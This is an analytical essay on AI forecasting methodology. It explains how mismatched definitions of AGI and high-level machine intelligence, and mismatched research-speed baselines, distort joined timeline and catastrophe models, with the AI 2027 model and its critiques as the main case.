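*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) compares nine definitions of AGI and similar concepts. Legg and Goertzel popularised the term AGI for a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can. OpenAI's charter asks for "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Marcus proposed five tests, including cooking in an arbitrary kitchen, which a system without a body would fail. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued that the language models of 2023 already qualified as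 AGI, so under their definition the probability of AGI would be 100%.

Morris and colleagues replace the single threshold with levels. A "competent" AGI performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, an "expert" AGI reaches the 90th percentile, and an "exceptional" AGI reaches the 99th. They place Legg's definition at the competent level and OpenAI's closer to the exceptional level.

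Other definitions differ even more. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* reserves "full" AGI for a system that does essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts. It also mentions leaked documents that reportedly show OpenAI's contract with Microsoft defined AGI as AI that generates $100 billion in revenue for OpenAI. A popular product could meet that definition while falling well short of full AGI.

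Some forecasts lack a complete definition of what they predict. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* examines Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" and concludes that the company's descriptions leave key aspects of the milestone unclear. It infers the missing details, but two modellers who use the forecast may infer different ones.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a Forecasting Research Institute post on a survey from April and May 2026, defines AGI more exactly. The system must be commercially available and, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. However, a footnote in the same post compares the AI with top human performance instead.

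The panel forecast whether and when more than half of its own members would agree that AGI existed, rather than forecasting the arrival of AGI directly. The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100 and, assuming it does, a median year of 2050. Together these figures imply only about a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%). A modeller who copies "median 2050" into a timeline module omits both the panel's role in judging whether AGI exists and the assumption that AGI arrives this century.

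The institute made a similar mistake in reporting an earlier survey of the same panel. Experts had predicted what share of the panel would say that the world in 2030 most closely matched a scenario of rapid AI progress. The average answer was 23%, and the report first presented this as the probability of the scenario. But someone who is certain that rapid progress won't happen might still expect 23% of the panel to say that it had. *Introducing LEAP* records that the institute has since corrected the wording. The pseudonymous writer titotal argues in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that respondents probably misread the long question too. If so, the 23% mixes answers to two questions. The institute maintains that its main findings are unaffected.

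### High-level machine intelligence

The MTAIR team chose the label HLMI because it thought people read assumptions about the nature of intelligence into the alternatives. It defines HLMI as machines that can, individually or collectively, perform "almost all economically-relevant information-processing tasks that are performed by humans", or can quickly learn to perform them.

The research group AI Impacts also uses the label HLMI in its surveys of AI researchers, but takes it to mean that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It asks respondents to ignore cases where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. Karnofsky quotes another definition, from an earlier survey by Müller and Bostrom, in which HLMI only has to carry out most professions as well as a typical human.

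Suppose AI can do office work and science about as well as people, at three times the cost, but no robot can wire a house. This would count as HLMI under MTAIR's definition but not under AI Impacts', because the machines are too expensive, no better than people and unable to do some physical work. Anything that meets AI Impacts' definition also meets MTAIR's, so MTAIR's milestone must be at least as probable by any date. Using the AI Impacts forecast in MTAIR's takeoff module would therefore make HLMI arrive too late in the model, even if the surveyed researchers were exactly right.

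### Where the definitions differ

The table sorts the main definitions by whether AI must be in use or only feasible, which tasks it must do, whether one system must do them all, and how much it may cost.

| Definition | Feasible or deployed | Tasks | One system or many | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, rough definition of transformative AI | Deployed, with historic effects | Any | Either | Not stated |
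| Cotra (2020), transformative AI | Effect on growth if used wherever profitable | Any | Either | Low enough to be profitable |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, transformative AI | Deployed in the definition, feasible in the survey | At least half of useful work | Either | Not stated |
| Morris and colleagues, competent AGI | Feasible | Most cognitive tasks | One | Not stated |
| Forecasting Research Institute, AGI | On sale | At least 90% of non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation | One | At most five times human cost |
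| MTAIR, HLMI | Feasible | Almost all information-processing tasks | Either | Not stated |
| AI Impacts, HLMI | Feasible | Every task | Either | Below human cost |

Modellers can't remove these differences by agreeing on the best definition, because different modules need different ones. According to AI Impacts (2014), AI that can replace a worker at a worker's price is the relevant milestone for the labour market and economic growth, but a system that matches people at any price already matters for how governments and companies respond, and for whether AI might acquire resources illicitly and cause destruction. An economic module therefore needs the date when AI can replace workers at their price, while a catastrophe module may need the date when it can match people at any price.

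The number of systems also matters, because a thousand narrow tools could automate most work without any of them being able to plan a takeover. Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked about both cases in a survey at AI conferences in 2018, which received 164 complete responses. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that many systems together could do 90% of paid tasks within 25 years, and that a single broad system could do so within 32.5 years. For 99% of tasks, both medians were 50 years.

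### Every task and every occupation

Differences in wording can move forecasts by decades, even when two definitions seem to describe the same event. The best evidence is AI Impacts' October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers with recent papers at six leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports that 1,714 of them forecast the arrival of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point when machines can do every *task* better and more cheaply than people. Another question, with 774 answers, asked about "full automation of labor", the point when machines can do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. Respondents to both questions were told to consider feasibility, not adoption.

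Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The table shows when the average reached 50%, with the two earlier surveys for comparison.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

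The 2016 survey of 352 researchers that *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes already showed a gap between forecasts for automating every task and forecasts for automating every occupation. Respondents expected the occupations to come later. But if occupations consist of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so the occupations should come first or at the same time.

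In the peer-reviewed version of October 2025, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues write that they do not know what explains the gap. They point to two differences between the questions. Only the question about tasks asked respondents to assume that science continues without major negative disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation likely to be among the last to become fully automatable. Thinking of hard cases may have led them to give later dates. In the 2024 preprint, the researchers also suggest that people may associate occupations more than tasks with physical work, or may have had adoption in mind despite the instructions.

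The form of the question also affected the survey's forecasts for the same milestone. People who gave a year for each probability put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while people who gave a probability for each year put it 34 years away. The gap between tasks and occupations is about four times as large as this 17-year difference.

The dates reflect what respondents expected three years ago. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 question can't show whether the gap has closed, because it combines tasks and occupations by asking about 90% of the tasks in every occupation. A modeller who uses the 2023 survey still has to choose between 2047 and 2116, and can't do so from the word "automation" alone.

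In the same survey, respondents assumed that HLMI would exist at some point, and the median respondent gave a 5% chance of extremely bad long-run outcomes, such as human extinction. That 5% is conditional on machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, so it would be a mistake to multiply it by the probability of AGI that only does office work.

### The size of the error

A short formula gives the size of such a mistake. Let B be a broad milestone and N a stricter one contained in it, so that N can't occur without B. Let C be a catastrophe that requires B. Futures with B either contain N or don't, so the correct probability is

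P(C) = P(N) × P(C | N) + (P(B) − P(N)) × P(C | B without N)

Suppose the timeline module supplies P(B), but the catastrophe specialists had N in mind and supply P(C | N). The joined model multiplies the two and gets P(B) × P(C | N), which applies the risk of the stricter milestone to every future with B. Subtracting the correct probability leaves

error = (P(B) − P(N)) × (P(C | N) − P(C | B without N))

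The first bracket is the probability that the broad milestone occurs without the strict one. The second is the difference in risk between the two kinds of future. The error disappears if either bracket is zero.

If P(B) = 0.6, P(N) = 0.3, P(C | N) = 0.2 and P(C | B without N) = 0.05, then 60 out of 100 futures contain B. Of these, 30 also contain N, and 6 of those end in catastrophe. The other 30 contain only B, and on average 1.5 of them end in catastrophe. The correct risk is therefore 7.5%. The joined model computes 0.6 × 0.2, or 12%, which is 4.5 percentage points (0.3 × 0.15) too high.

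In the earlier example of AI that can do desk work, the risk rose from 2% to 6%. That example was the special case in which the weaker AI can't cause the disaster at all, so the error was (0.6 − 0.2) × (0.1 − 0), or 4 percentage points.

A mismatch can also understate the risk. The second bracket is negative if the futures without N are more dangerous. For instance, AI that can design a pathogen might be more dangerous before other AI can build defences. The mismatch can also run the other way, with the forecasters supplying P(N) and the catastrophe specialists supplying P(C | B). In the example, P(C | B) is 0.075/0.6, or 12.5%, so the joined model gives 0.3 × 0.125, or 3.75%. That is half the correct figure, because only half of the futures with B contain N.

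### Definitions that overlap

For many pairs of definitions, neither implies the other. Karnofsky describes AI that is worse than people in most domains but speeds up science as much as the Industrial Revolution sped up technology. Such AI would be transformative without being HLMI. Machines could also become able to do every task while regulation keeps growth at 3%, which would meet the definition of HLMI but not Cotra's definition of transformative AI.

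Suppose a timeline module forecasts very fast growth, and a catastrophe module takes the probability of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as its input. The next table gives invented shares for the four kinds of future, before and after a law that slows the use of AI but not its development.

| Future | Risk of catastrophe | Share without the law | Share with the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI and fast growth | 20% | 30% | 15% |
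| HLMI only | 10% | 10% | 25% |
| Fast growth only | 2% | 10% | 5% |
| Neither | 0% | 50% | 55% |

Without the law, fast growth and HLMI both have a probability of 40%, so the modules appear to agree. The joined model multiplies 40% by the 17.5% risk given HLMI, which gives a risk of 7%, close to the correct 7.2%.

The law halves the probability of fast growth to 20%, so the risk in the joined model also halves, to 3.5%. But the law leaves the probability of HLMI unchanged, so the correct risk falls only to 5.6%. The joined model therefore overstates the law's effect, showing a reduction of 3.5 percentage points instead of 1.6. A mismatch that hardly affects a forecast can badly distort a comparison of policies, and such comparisons are often the reason for building the model.

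### If the milestones arrive close together

Someone who expects AI to automate AI research might reply that the definitions hardly matter, because AI that can do desk work will soon solve robotics, cut its own costs and do everything else. If so, P(B) − P(N) in the formula is small.

The size of the error depends on the deadline as well as the delay. Suppose N always arrives a fixed number of years after B, and B has a 3% chance of arriving in each year around 2070. If B arrives before a 2070 deadline, N misses the deadline only if the time remaining is shorter than the delay. With a ten-year delay, the gap between the probabilities of B and N arriving by 2070 is 30 points, as in the worked example, and the error is 4.5 points. With a two-year delay, the gap is 6 points and the error is 0.9 points, which few users of such a model would notice.

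But a two-year delay matters if a forecaster thinks B is imminent. If B has a 15% chance of arriving in each of the two years before a 2030 deadline, the gap is again 30 points. The objection is therefore strongest for distant deadlines. It also depends on N following B. If a ban or a technical barrier might stop N for good, the gap remains no matter how late the deadline is.

Researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey considered it possible but unlikely that other milestones would quickly follow HLMI. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would become dramatically faster within two years of HLMI, and 80% within 30 years. For AI vastly better than people at all professions, the medians over the same periods were 10% and 60%. Respondents also thought there was about an even chance that the argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI research by AI makes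 progress more than ten times faster within five years, is broadly correct. Their answers are three years old, and none of these questions is about the step from desk work to physical work.

The delay between capability and growth looks longer. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey, which ended in February 2026, of 69 leading economists and others. In one scenario, AI in 2030 runs companies as well as a competent chief executive and outperforms all software engineers, and robots do nearly all household and industrial tasks. Assuming this scenario, the median economist predicted that American output would be growing 3.5% a year by 2050, compared with 2.5% without the assumption. The 80% interval ran from 1% to 7%.

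Cotra's threshold of 20% is almost three times the top of that interval. The economists cited shortages of energy and chips, and the decades that passed between the spread of electricity or computers and the resulting productivity gains. Some also doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has. That last argument is not decisive, since it would also have counted against the Industrial Revolution. Still, a modeller who substitutes a capability milestone for Cotra's growth milestone is rejecting the median view of these economists, and should do so deliberately.

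### Bridging estimates

The mismatch can be corrected with a bridging estimate, P(N | B), which is the probability that the strict milestone N has arrived by a given date if the broad milestone B has. In the worked example, this probability is 0.5. Multiplying it by the forecasters' P(B) of 0.6 gives 0.3, the value of P(N) to use in the catastrophe module.

The estimate needs a date because N becomes more likely as time passes after B. For example, let B be HLMI and N the dramatic acceleration of progress, which the survey medians give a 20% chance of following within two years and an 80% chance within 30. Suppose HLMI has a 30% chance of arriving in 2040 and a 30% chance of arriving in 2068. By 2070, the early arrival contributes 0.3 × 0.8 to the probability of N and the late one 0.3 × 0.2, for a total of 0.3. Dividing by the 0.6 probability that HLMI has arrived by then gives a bridging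 estimate of 0.5 for 2070. If the forecasters later decide that HLMI will arrive either in 2040 or not at all, the estimate rises to 0.8, so they have to recalculate it whenever the timeline changes.

Dividing one published forecast by another to estimate a conditional probability is risky. In the 2023 survey, the chance of machines doing every task by 2047 was 50%, and the chance of their doing every occupation by then was lower. Doing every task implies doing every occupation, so dividing the first chance by the second would give a probability above 100% that machines do every task if they do every occupation. The same people need to answer both questions, or the conditional question itself.

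Bridging estimates take time and expertise. There may be no specialists in the step from one milestone to another, which can involve robotics, prices and regulation at once. The catastrophe specialists also have to supply P(C | B without N), or the model will leave out the 1.5 futures in 100 where the weaker AI causes the catastrophe. Definitions that only partly overlap need two bridging estimates, because N can then also occur without B. Nine definitions form 36 pairs, but a project needs to bridge only eight of them if it chooses one definition and links the others to it.

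Even a rough estimate of P(N | B) is much better than none. If experts can say only that it lies between 0.3 and 0.7, the risk in the worked example lies between 5.7% and 9.3%. A modeller who joins the modules without a bridging estimate in effect assumes that P(N | B) is 1, which gives the uncorrected risk of 12%, above the whole range.

If the catastrophe specialists are still available, an easier option is to give them the forecasters' definition and ask for P(C | B) directly. In the example they should answer 12.5%, which gives the correct total of 7.5%. But to reach that answer they have to judge for themselves how often N accompanies B. Their figure then contains an unrecorded forecast of AI progress, which the forecasters can't check or update when their own views change.

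## Quantities measured from different baselines: the AI 2027 timeline model

Two modules can define a quantity the same way but measure it from different baselines. "AI makes research 10% faster" may mean faster than research without any AI, or faster than last year's research, which already used some AI. If one module passes only the number 1.1 to another, the baseline is lost. The timeline model behind the AI 2027 scenario is a well-documented case, because its builders published the code and an outside critic criticized it in detail.

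*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) presents a scenario in which AI might overtake people within a few years, supported by separate forecasts of computing power, timelines, takeoff and other subjects. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, co-author Eli Lifland said that the team had carried the computing forecast more or less straight into the scenario. He said the timelines and takeoff forecasts came later and mainly explained the team's reasoning, because changing the scenario's dates would have been a lot of work.

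The model forecasts when a leading AI company will have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task that the company's best engineer does, but much faster and more cheaply. In the AI 2027 scenario, this happens in March 2027. According to AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the two versions of the model gave medians of August 2027 and December 2028 with Lifland's estimates, while Lifland's own median was 2030 and Daniel Kokotajlo's was 2028. "The AI 2027 date" used in another model could therefore be any of these five dates.

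### The parts of the model

The main input is the time horizon, a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. An AI with an 80% time horizon of one hour succeeds 80% of the time at tasks that take a person an hour. The simulation started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon of 15 minutes.

The simpler version of the model, called time horizon extension, continues the trend until it reaches the horizon at which the forecaster expects a superhuman coder. Lifland set this at ten years of work, and another forecaster at six weeks. With 2,000 working hours in a year, increasing the horizon from 15 minutes to ten years requires just over 16 doublings, or 73 months at the median 4.5 months per doubling. The forecasters gave roughly equal weight to this exponential trend and a superexponential one, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The same increase then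 takes 37 months.

The team preferred the second version, benchmarks and gaps, which has more joins:

1. The forecasters estimate when AI will saturate RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research engineering problems. Saturation means matching the best human score.
2. From that date the time horizon grows until AI can reliably do well-specified projects that take a person weeks.
3. The forecasters add estimates of the remaining gaps between such an AI and a superhuman coder. One of them, engineering complexity, covers the step to much larger bodies of code. Together the gaps come to about two years.

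Both versions measure the remaining work in "2024-months", the progress the field makes in a month at its 2024 pace. What the team calls the AI R&D progress multiplier then converts this into calendar time. At a multiplier of 2, researchers make two months of progress in one. Lifland's median estimates of the multiplier were 1.1 at the start and 8.5 once a superhuman coder exists. The code applied the multiplier only to progress in algorithms, which it treated as half of all progress, and kept the other half, growth in computing power, at the 2024 pace.

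### The research-speed multiplier

In June 2025 titotal, a computational physicist and the pseudonymous critic of the LEAP survey, published a long critique of the model. One of its main findings concerned the 1.1 multiplier, which compares current research with research without AI, since one forecaster had put the benefit of chatbots and coding assistants at 3–30%. A multiplier of 1 therefore means no help from AI, and the figure for 2022 should be close to 1. But when titotal ran the model backwards, it gave about 0.6 for 2022, which taken literally means that researchers worked more slowly that year than they would have without any AI.

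The fault lay in how the code filled in the values between the start and the superhuman coder. It raised the whole multiplier by a constant percentage for each month of progress, from 1.1 to 8.5. Lifland had meant to apply constant percentage growth only to the part above 1, from 0.1 to 7.5. If p is the progress since the start in 2024-months, and a superhuman coder requires 60 of them, the two formulas are

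coded: multiplier = 1.1 × (8.5 / 1.1)^(p/60)

intended: multiplier = 1 + 0.1 × (7.5 / 0.1)^(p/60)

| Progress since the start (2024-months) | Coded multiplier | Intended multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| −36 | 0.32 | 1.01 |
| 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 30 | 3.06 | 1.87 |
| 60 | 8.50 | 8.50 |

Averaging the 0.32 with 1 for computing power gives an overall speed of 0.66, close to titotal's 0.6, which came from another forecaster's estimates. In the forecast itself, halfway to the superhuman coder, the simulated researchers improved their algorithms about 60% faster than Lifland intended, so the model predicted that milestone too early.

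The AI Futures Project says this was a coding error. It points out that the original code stored each multiplier minus one, which would be strange if Lifland had not meant to use that quantity. Anyone could have found the error by running this part of the model backwards in isolation. Still, the error was the loss of a baseline, since nothing in the coded formula marks 1 as the speed of research without AI.

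The same 1.1 was also part of a genuine interface mismatch. A 2024-month already includes the help that researchers got from AI in 2024, which the team later put at 3–8%. The code multiplied 2024-months by 1.1, a figure relative to no AI, and so counted that help twice. The correct starting multiplier, relative to 2024, is between 1.1/1.08 and 1.1/1.03, or about 1.02 to 1.07. The estimates in 2024-months and the 1.1 were each reasonable on their own, so finding the error required comparing their baselines. The error exaggerated the speed of progress by a few percent at most.

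### Faults at the other joins

The write-up of the second version showed a curve that the team had fitted to past RE-Bench scores, which gave an 80% interval for saturation from early 2026 to early 2027. titotal found that the simulation never used this curve. It used intervals that each forecaster had entered by hand: September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland, and August 2025 to November 2026 for the other main forecaster. titotal first claimed that the write-up left out these intervals, then retracted the claim when the team pointed to the table that contained them.

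This was a matter of presentation. The dates in the simulation did refer to RE-Bench saturation, as the next step required, but readers could easily have thought that the data had determined those dates. The fitted curve also depended on judgment, because the team assumed that scores would level off at about 2.0, above the saturation score of 1.5. As titotal noted, AI would never saturate the benchmark if the ceiling were 1.4.

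The next connection between modules had a mismatch in the doubling time of the time horizon. The forecasters reduced it from 4.5 to about 3 months at RE-Bench saturation, partly because superexponential growth would have shortened it by then. This estimate was a compromise between exponential and superexponential growth, but the code used it in both kinds of run, even though the doubling time in an exponential run is constant by definition. After saturation, the horizon has to grow from about 2.5 to 100 hours, which is 5.3 doublings. In an exponential run this should take 24 months before any speed-up from AI, but the code allowed 16.

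While the first mismatch made the superhuman coder arrive too early in exponential runs, a second one, in the estimate for the engineering complexity gap, made it arrive too late in superexponential runs. The estimate assumed that the horizon would still be doubling every 3 months when AI reached the gap. In a superexponential run, the horizon would by then have doubled about eight more times, and titotal calculated that the doubling time would have fallen to about 1.2 months. If crossing the gap takes four doublings, for example, the estimate would allow 12 months, but the rest of the simulation implies less than five.

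titotal's critique also contained a mismatch. It plotted the model's time horizons and METR's on one graph to judge how well the model fitted the past, but the two use different baselines. The second version of the model starts from the point where AI matches top experts on RE-Bench, so it defines a task's length as the time top experts would need. METR uses the time taken by the people it actually recruits, who are slower. The AI Futures Project estimates that the same AI has a horizon perhaps five times longer on METR's scale. That is 2.3 doublings, or about ten months at 4.5 months each. The write-up had not mentioned the difference, which made the mistake easy to make, but the team has since added it.

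titotal also noticed that the co-author Scott Alexander had posted a graph of 50% time horizons with a label that said 80%. Alexander corrected it. The simulation did not use the graph, so this was another fault of presentation, but it could have become a mismatch in someone else's work. An AI's 50% horizon was then about four times its 80% horizon. A modeller who copied a value from the mislabelled graph would have put AI two doublings, or about nine months, ahead of its real position.

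### What the authors accepted and rejected

The team paid titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, $500 each. It accepted that the interpolation was wrong and that it should have looked more closely at individual runs and at backcasts, which run the model into the past. It withdrew one argument for superexponential growth and called the rest underdeveloped. The team also conceded problems in how it had combined the parts of the second version, especially the RE-Bench and time horizon steps. It agreed that the RE-Bench step served little purpose and was partly a result of time pressure. It conceded that its method for the lower doubling time in exponential runs was not ideal, but thought the effect on the results was small. It said only that titotal might be right about the engineering complexity gap.

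Correcting the interpolation alone moved the median date of a superhuman coder by nine months. All the corrections prompted by the two critics, together with a few of the team's own, moved the simpler version's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. The median wait from the model's release in April 2025 almost doubled, from 28 months to 55.

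The team rejected the conclusion that the model was bad. titotal argued that it had too many parameters for 11 data points, and showed that six curves that arguably fit past data put the superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to never. The team liked this demonstration but replied that people still have to make decisions that depend on AI timelines. It considered a model with stated guesses better than intuition alone, and argued that leaving out an important influence would only turn it into an unstated adjustment. It also defended adjusting fitted curves by judgment, and said that it should have given superexponential growth more weight than Lifland's original 45%. This is a fair defence of publishing a model, but a weaker one of relying on its median, given how far the corrections moved it.

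The AI Futures Project considers errors of this size normal in the field. As an example, Kokotajlo cites Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, an earlier simulation of how AI speeds up AI research, which inspired much of the AI 2027 model. Correcting some of the earlier model's key parameters moves its median date for transformative AI from around 2040 to around 2030. This appears to be a parameter error and not an interface mismatch. Computing power and algorithms improved faster than Davidson had expected, so the inputs had the wrong values, but their definitions were consistent across the model.

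### Two meanings of "time horizon"

The dispute over superexponential growth depends partly on how task length is defined. The team uses the human-relative definition, in which a task's length is the time people need to complete it. Under the intrinsic definition, length is the difficulty of the task itself, for example how many steps it has.

Suppose an AI is better than people at every coding task, however long. Its human-relative time horizon is infinite, because it succeeds on tasks of any length that people can do. Its intrinsic horizon may still be finite, because some tasks have more steps than even this AI can manage. An exponential trend never reaches infinity, so if such an AI ever arrives, the human-relative trend must become superexponential at some point, as METR's researchers also argued. Even then, the intrinsic trend would not have to become superexponential.

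This argument doesn't show when the acceleration starts. titotal also doubted that it could be as extreme as the formula implies. Late in a superexponential run, AI takes only about five weeks to go from tasks that would take a person a thousand years to tasks that would take ten thousand years. An AI that worked 30 times as fast as a person would need 33 years to finish a thousand-year task, so it is hard to see what developers could change in five weeks to cause that jump.

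Lifland replies that very long tasks mostly require the same few skills, such as planning and correcting mistakes, so an AI that improves at these skills improves at all long tasks together. Short tasks depend more on specialised knowledge, which AI has to acquire piece by piece. This argument makes acceleration plausible, but neither it nor past data establish how strong the acceleration is. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence that growth in METR's 50% horizon has sped up, apparently because of reasoning models. But two straight lines on a logarithmic scale described the change best, which suggests that growth shifted once to a faster exponential rate rather than accelerating continuously.

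In the superexponential formula, if the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one is 10% shorter than the last, infinitely many doublings take 4.5/0.1, or 45 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months even if it starts at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. The team answers that a doubling time belongs to a particular horizon, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. That is reasonable, but the two inputs look independent in the code, so a user may update the starting horizon and leave a doubling time that no longer matches it.

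A time horizon also depends on which tasks AI attempts. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that, compared with METR's tasks, the 50% horizon is about 20 times as long on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, and a half to a third as long on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports a much larger gap between METR's tasks and company work for 80% horizons. Its estimates on METR's scale are 33 times the horizon that OpenAI measured on its internal work and 41 times Google's. The two comparisons use different success rates and different tasks, so they don't directly contradict each other. Under either one, a modeller who took METR's figure as a measure of work inside companies would overestimate the horizon.

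METR has also changed its own task set. *METR Time Horizons* reports that version 1.1 added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, and that the estimated growth rate rose. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) adopted the new version and shortened their estimates of the doubling time, partly for this reason and partly because new AI systems had done well. Kokotajlo also reduced the horizon required for full automation of coding from three years to one. At four months per doubling, that change alone brings the milestone forward by about six months. Someone who combined the new growth rate with the old three-year requirement would be applying only one of two changes that were made together.

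### How the AI Futures Model joined timelines and takeoff

AI 2027 had a timelines forecast that ended with a superhuman coder and a separate takeoff forecast that began with one. In December 2025 the team replaced both with a single simulation, the AI Futures Model. Its central variable is effective compute, the computing power developers would need to match a given AI using the training methods of a fixed reference date. As effective compute grows, AI gets better at coding and at research taste, the ability to choose experiments and learn from them. These improvements speed up research, which increases effective compute further.

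The same equations apply to all three stages of the simulation. The first stage ends with an Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a company's entire coding staff. The second ends with a superhuman AI researcher, and the third continues to superintelligence. Takeoff therefore starts from the computing power, workforce and AI abilities that the simulation has reached at that point, and nobody has to pass a date from one forecast to another.

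This matters because some of the same conditions lead to both early arrival and fast takeoff. One measure of takeoff is how much less time each doubling of research speed takes than the one before, counting only improvements in research taste. The doublings shorten at least as quickly as in the AI 2027 takeoff forecast in 17% of all runs, but in 35% of the runs that reach a superhuman coder in 2027. A modeller who took an arrival date of 2027 from one module and the overall takeoff forecast from another would get 17% instead of the joined model's 35%. The link between early arrival and fast takeoff is itself an assumption. Kokotajlo suspects that a late arrival could lead to a very fast takeoff, because companies would have accumulated so much computing power by then.

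With the parameters at their medians, the new model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2031. The simpler AI 2027 version, with superexponential growth, had predicted one in January 2027. The team attributed about two years of the five-year difference to a smaller effect of AI on research before the milestone. The old model had assumed, without the team noticing, that doubling the speed of research would double the growth of software efficiency forever, even though new improvements get harder to find. About one year each came from revised parameters, slower growth in computing power and staff, and including the computing power that experiments need.

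### METR's objection and the change of measure

The first stage still used time horizons to determine how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a research note from February 2026, Thomas Kwa objected that this made the result far too sensitive to one of the model's 33 parameters. That parameter is the ratio of the difficulty of one doubling of the time horizon to that of the doubling before it. Changing the ratio could move the Automated Coder's predicted arrival from 2028 to 2049. Kwa suspects that nobody can estimate the ratio precisely, because the time horizon is too poorly defined.

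The April 2025 figures show why the ratio has so much influence. The table gives the time needed to get from 15 minutes to ten years, assuming the first doubling takes 4.5 months and AI provides no speed-up.

| Each doubling takes | Months to a ten-year horizon |
|---|---|
| 20% less time than the last | 22 |
| 10% less | 37 |
| The same time | 73 |
| 5% more | 109 |

Lifland's own judgments differ by almost as much. Lifland compared the difficulty of several steps without looking at what the comparisons implied for the model. The step from hours to weeks suggested that each doubling was about 7% easier than the last, and the step from weeks to years suggested that each was 30% easier.

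Kwa's alternative has eight parameters and no time horizon. It tracks the share f of AI research tasks that AI can automate, and multiplies human labour by 1/(1 − f). If AI can do a quarter of the tasks, the same people can concentrate on the remaining three quarters, so their labour goes 1.33 times as far. With no automation the multiplier is 1, so the formula avoids the kind of impossible value that titotal found for 2022. The median run reaches 99% automation in 2032. Kwa spent only about 15 hours on the model and chose its parameters by educated guess. The model still has a difficult interface, because someone has to judge how effective compute translates into the share of tasks that AI can do.

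By August 2026 the AI Futures Project had come to a similar view. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write that it is unclear what time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They also acknowledge that disagreement about superexponential growth leads to vastly different predictions. They still use the time horizon and AI companies' revenue as methods, but give the most weight to a third, coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers.

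Their simplest version extrapolates uplift minus one, the quantity that Lifland had meant to use in the 2025 code. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus one then grows from 1 to 19 in 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. All three methods gave similar dates, which the team found encouraging. The agreement is limited support, because the same people chose the parameters for each method, and they acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

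Estimates of uplift also differ in what they measure. The evidence for Kokotajlo's figure of 2 included a METR experiment that found 1.04 to 1.2, a survey of Anthropic's staff that averaged 4, and a private estimate of 1.7. The private estimate covers all the labour in AI research, while the other two are about coding. METR thinks its figures are too low, because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part.

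### Baselines that move as AI improves

The August revision uncovered another baseline mismatch, which *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* lists among minor code changes. The code estimated how much effective compute each doubling of the time horizon requires by comparing recent growth in horizons with recent growth in effective compute. It took the effective compute growth from a simulated history in which people had no help from AI, because this was easier to calculate. It then applied the estimate to a forecast in which AI does help.

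Suppose the horizon has doubled every four months while effective compute grew by 12 units a year, of which only 10 would have come without AI's help. Each doubling took four units. The code would use the slower growth of 10 units a year and calculate only 3.3 units per doubling. Because the forecast still adds 12 units a year, the horizon would then double every 3.3 months, although nothing about the trend has changed. The simulation counts the help from AI twice, just as the 2025 model did when it multiplied 2024-months by 1.1. The approximation was harmless while AI contributed almost nothing to research, but got worse as AI improved.

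A moving baseline can also distort a comparison between a forecast and reality. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on measurable predictions was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to 75%. The score for research speed was among the lowest. The AI Futures Project explained that it had overestimated how much AI was helping in early 2025, and that its estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for early 2025. AI's contribution therefore grew significantly during 2025 if measured from the corrected starting point, but hardly at all if measured from the original one.

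In November 2026 a METR investigation estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes the threshold for this in Anthropic's safety policy as twice the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI was contributing much to the research. Under that wording the baseline stays fixed as AI improves, whereas "twice as fast as last year" would become harder to satisfy each year.

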